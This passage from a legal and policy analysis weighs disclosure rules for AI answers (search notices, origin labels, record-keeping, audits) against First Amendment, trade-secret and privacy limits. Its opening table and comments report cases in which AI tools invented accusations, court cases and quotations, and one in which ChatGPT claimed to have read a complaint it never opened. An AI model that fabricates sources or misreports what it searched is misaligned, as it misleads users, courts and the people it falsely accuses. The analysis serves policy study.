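| Search notice | "No search", contradicting ChatGPT's claim to have read the complaint | "Searched", which is true but makes a baseless claim look sourced | "No search", contradicting the lawyer's belief | Unknown, because the opinion doesn't establish what CoCounsel searched |
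| Supported citations | Exposes an accusation with no source | Exposes accusations found on none of the linked pages | Exposes the invented cases | Exposes the false quotations, and the misstated holdings if the checker reads the decisions |
| Origin labels | "From memory" | Unknown for most statements | "From memory", though the cases never existed | Unknown |
| Stored records | Prove that the system opened no document | Show which text reached the model | Prove that the system retrieved no decisions | Show whether the model had the real decisions |
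| Audited error rates | Warn that ChatGPT invents facts about people | Warn that overviews make unsupported claims | Warn that ChatGPT invents cases | Warn that CoCounsel misstates cases, if tests find that it does |
| Liability only | Walters lost | The publishers won an injunction | The court fined the lawyers, not OpenAI | The court punished the lawyer, and the tool's maker was not a party |

The search notice works well in the two cases where nothing was retrieved, but badly in Munich. A reader there who saw "searched" above the accusations, with a law firm's article as the first link, would have had more reason to believe them. An inspector would have found nothing wrong, because the notice would have been accurate.

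In *Mata*, an accurate origin label could also have misled the reader, because "From memory" suggests that the model was recalling a case from its training, when it had made the case up. "No source found" would have been clearer.

*Farris* is the hardest case to assess. In an extract printed by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges doubted that the false quotations were just citation mix-ups. The model probably composed them, but it could have done so with or without the real decisions in its input. Stored records would probably show whether it had those decisions, but they would have protected Farris only if someone had read them before his lawyer filed the brief. According to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, the lawyer had only recently started using CoCounsel.

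### Compelled speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts apply to disclosure laws:

- Strict scrutiny is the default for laws that dictate what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and few laws pass.
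- Intermediate scrutiny, from the *Central Hudson* case, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review, which also applies to commercial speech, is the most lenient. The disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome.

Courts disagree about when the lenient test applies, and some judges would confine it to laws against misleading advertising. The requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial" is also stricter than it sounds. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have struck down cancer warnings for two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk.

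The first major test for AI is xAI's challenge to California's training-data law. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He reasoned that the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used the *Zauderer* test outside cases of misleading advertising. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win later, and xAI has appealed.

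Supporters of the law compare its disclosures to ingredient labels, according to the privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026). The comparison fits a search notice, which states a simple fact about the product, better than it fits an origin label, for which the provider would have to guess what the answer drew on.

A ruling on California's climate laws gives a better idea of where the limits may lie. On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges treated these reports as factual commercial speech. They found that the state probably couldn't require reports on emissions from suppliers and customers, or on how climate change might affect a company's business.

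Companies would have had to report their suppliers' emissions using other firms' data or industry averages. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges considered neither accurate enough to justify the duty under strict scrutiny. The ruling is preliminary, and a larger panel or the Supreme Court could still change it.

By this reasoning, a search notice has the best chance of surviving a court challenge, since it reports a fact about the provider's own system. An origin label does too, so a court might treat it as commercial speech. But the state would have to show that the label directly advanced its purpose, which would be hard if the labels were often wrong. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be more cautious about disclosures that make a product look harmful than about those that explain how it works.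 "No pages opened" is therefore safer wording than "this answer may be unreliable".

Of the six rules, a duty to cite every claim would be the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. An AI answer about history or politics isn't an advertisement, and a law that made providers remove uncited sentences would change the answer itself, so a court could well apply strict scrutiny. A narrower rule could require only that any link a provider chooses to show supports the sentence beside it, which would resemble ordinary laws against misleading product claims.

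Lawmakers would need evidence that readers are being misled. California defended its climate laws as a way to prevent misleading speech, but Morrison Foerster reports that the judges found too little evidence that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. Audits of real AI citations could provide such evidence for a citation rule.

The two rules that rely on outsiders raise fewer problems. If a regulator tests products and publishes the results, the provider doesn't have to say anything. Requiring reports to a regulator does compel speech, but a court can still uphold the requirement. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report their costs, profits and reasons for raising prices. One judge dissented in part because he thought the state couldn't force companies to explain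 their pricing strategy.

A court can also strike down a valid disclosure duty because other parts of the same law are invalid. In *Fresenius Med. Care Orange County, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a disclosure about health coverage was permissible under *Zauderer* but couldn't be separated from unconstitutional parts of the same law. A legislature that combined search notices with origin labels should state that each duty remains in force if a court strikes down the other.

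### Trade secrets

Providers may object that disclosure would reveal how their systems work. xAI argues that California's training-data law takes its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, expects this argument to be difficult to make, because specific methods are easier to protect as secrets than general descriptions. Courts also weigh the economic harm to the company, the law's public purpose, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret.

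A search notice does not reveal the provider's methods, and providers already show users the addresses of cited pages, so they can hardly call those secret. The model's complete input is more sensitive because it can include hidden instructions and show how the provider selects and filters search results. Hattingh acknowledges that disclosure to regulators, without publication, might serve some of the public interest. Courts can also order the parties to keep such evidence confidential.

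Trade-secret claims can undermine a disclosure duty, as Oregon's drug-price law shows. The law lets companies mark information as a trade secret, and the state then keeps that information off its website unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020, companies had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports. The industry's trade association, citing the state agency's annual report, put the number at more than 10,500 by December 2023. According to the Ninth Circuit, the state had not published any of the claimed information. An AI law could avoid this problem by listing facts that no provider may treat as secret, such as whether a search ran and which pages the system opened.

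### Privacy of stored questions

A duty to keep complete records would create a large store of people's questions to AI systems about illnesses, debts and crimes. Hackers could steal these records, and opponents in lawsuits could demand them. A duty to cite sources creates a different risk, because it could lead AI systems to search more often and so send more of people's questions to search companies. Microsoft's *Web search* warns developers that the company's usual data protection agreement doesn't cover data that the tool sends to Bing.

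The law could reduce the risk by setting a deletion date, requiring encryption, and allowing access only to records relevant to a particular dispute. Providers could also store users' names separately from their questions. But they would have to keep a link between the two, because without it Tarnwick would have no record that its customer received the false sentence about the Hull plant.

Another option is to give the user the complete record as a signed file and let the provider keep only the file's fingerprint. The user could then decide whether to share the file, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had altered it. This would have suited Riehl, who was willing to help Walters, but it would do little for a company whose lost customers had deleted the file or never knew they had it.

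### Small providers and open models

The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, doesn't control the search tools that other people connect to it and never sees their users' questions. Duties to display notices and keep records would therefore have to fall on whoever runs the finished service, though someone running a model at home for personal use has nobody else to notify.

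The burden on small services varies greatly between rules. A search notice costs little for a service of any size, and storage costs grow with the number of answers. An audit is a heavier burden for small services because checking 1,000 answers takes 67 hours whether the product has ten thousand users or a hundred million. Regulators could run shared audits and charge providers according to their revenue.

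Lawmakers could also exempt small services, as California's AI-marking law does by covering only those with more than one million monthly users. That threshold would exempt many specialized tools for lawyers or doctors, where a few wrong answers can do serious harm. A lower threshold for legal and medical products would bring these tools under the law, but it would also cause more disputes about which products qualify.

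### Pressure to cite something for everything

A provider that faces a penalty for uncited claims has a reason to attach the nearest plausible link. The experiment by van Dort and Heuss shows how easily this could happen. They strengthened a few components of a model, which restored most of its missing citations while barely changing its answers. The law would then produce more links without giving readers better evidence.

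One reply is to let providers leave a claim uncited if they mark it "no source found", and to penalize a bad citation more heavily than a marked gap. Let B be the penalty for a citation that doesn't support its claim, G the smaller penalty for a marked gap, and s the probability that the page supports the claim. Citing the page is cheaper for the provider only if

(1 − s)B < G, or s > 1 − G/B.

If the penalty for citing a page that doesn't support a claim is four times the penalty for marking the claim "no source found", the provider does best to cite only pages that are more than 75% likely to support the claim. If there is no penalty for a missing source, the provider can avoid all risk by marking every sentence "no source found". The penalty for missing sources could be mild, such as having to publish the share of claims without one, which would let customers compare products.
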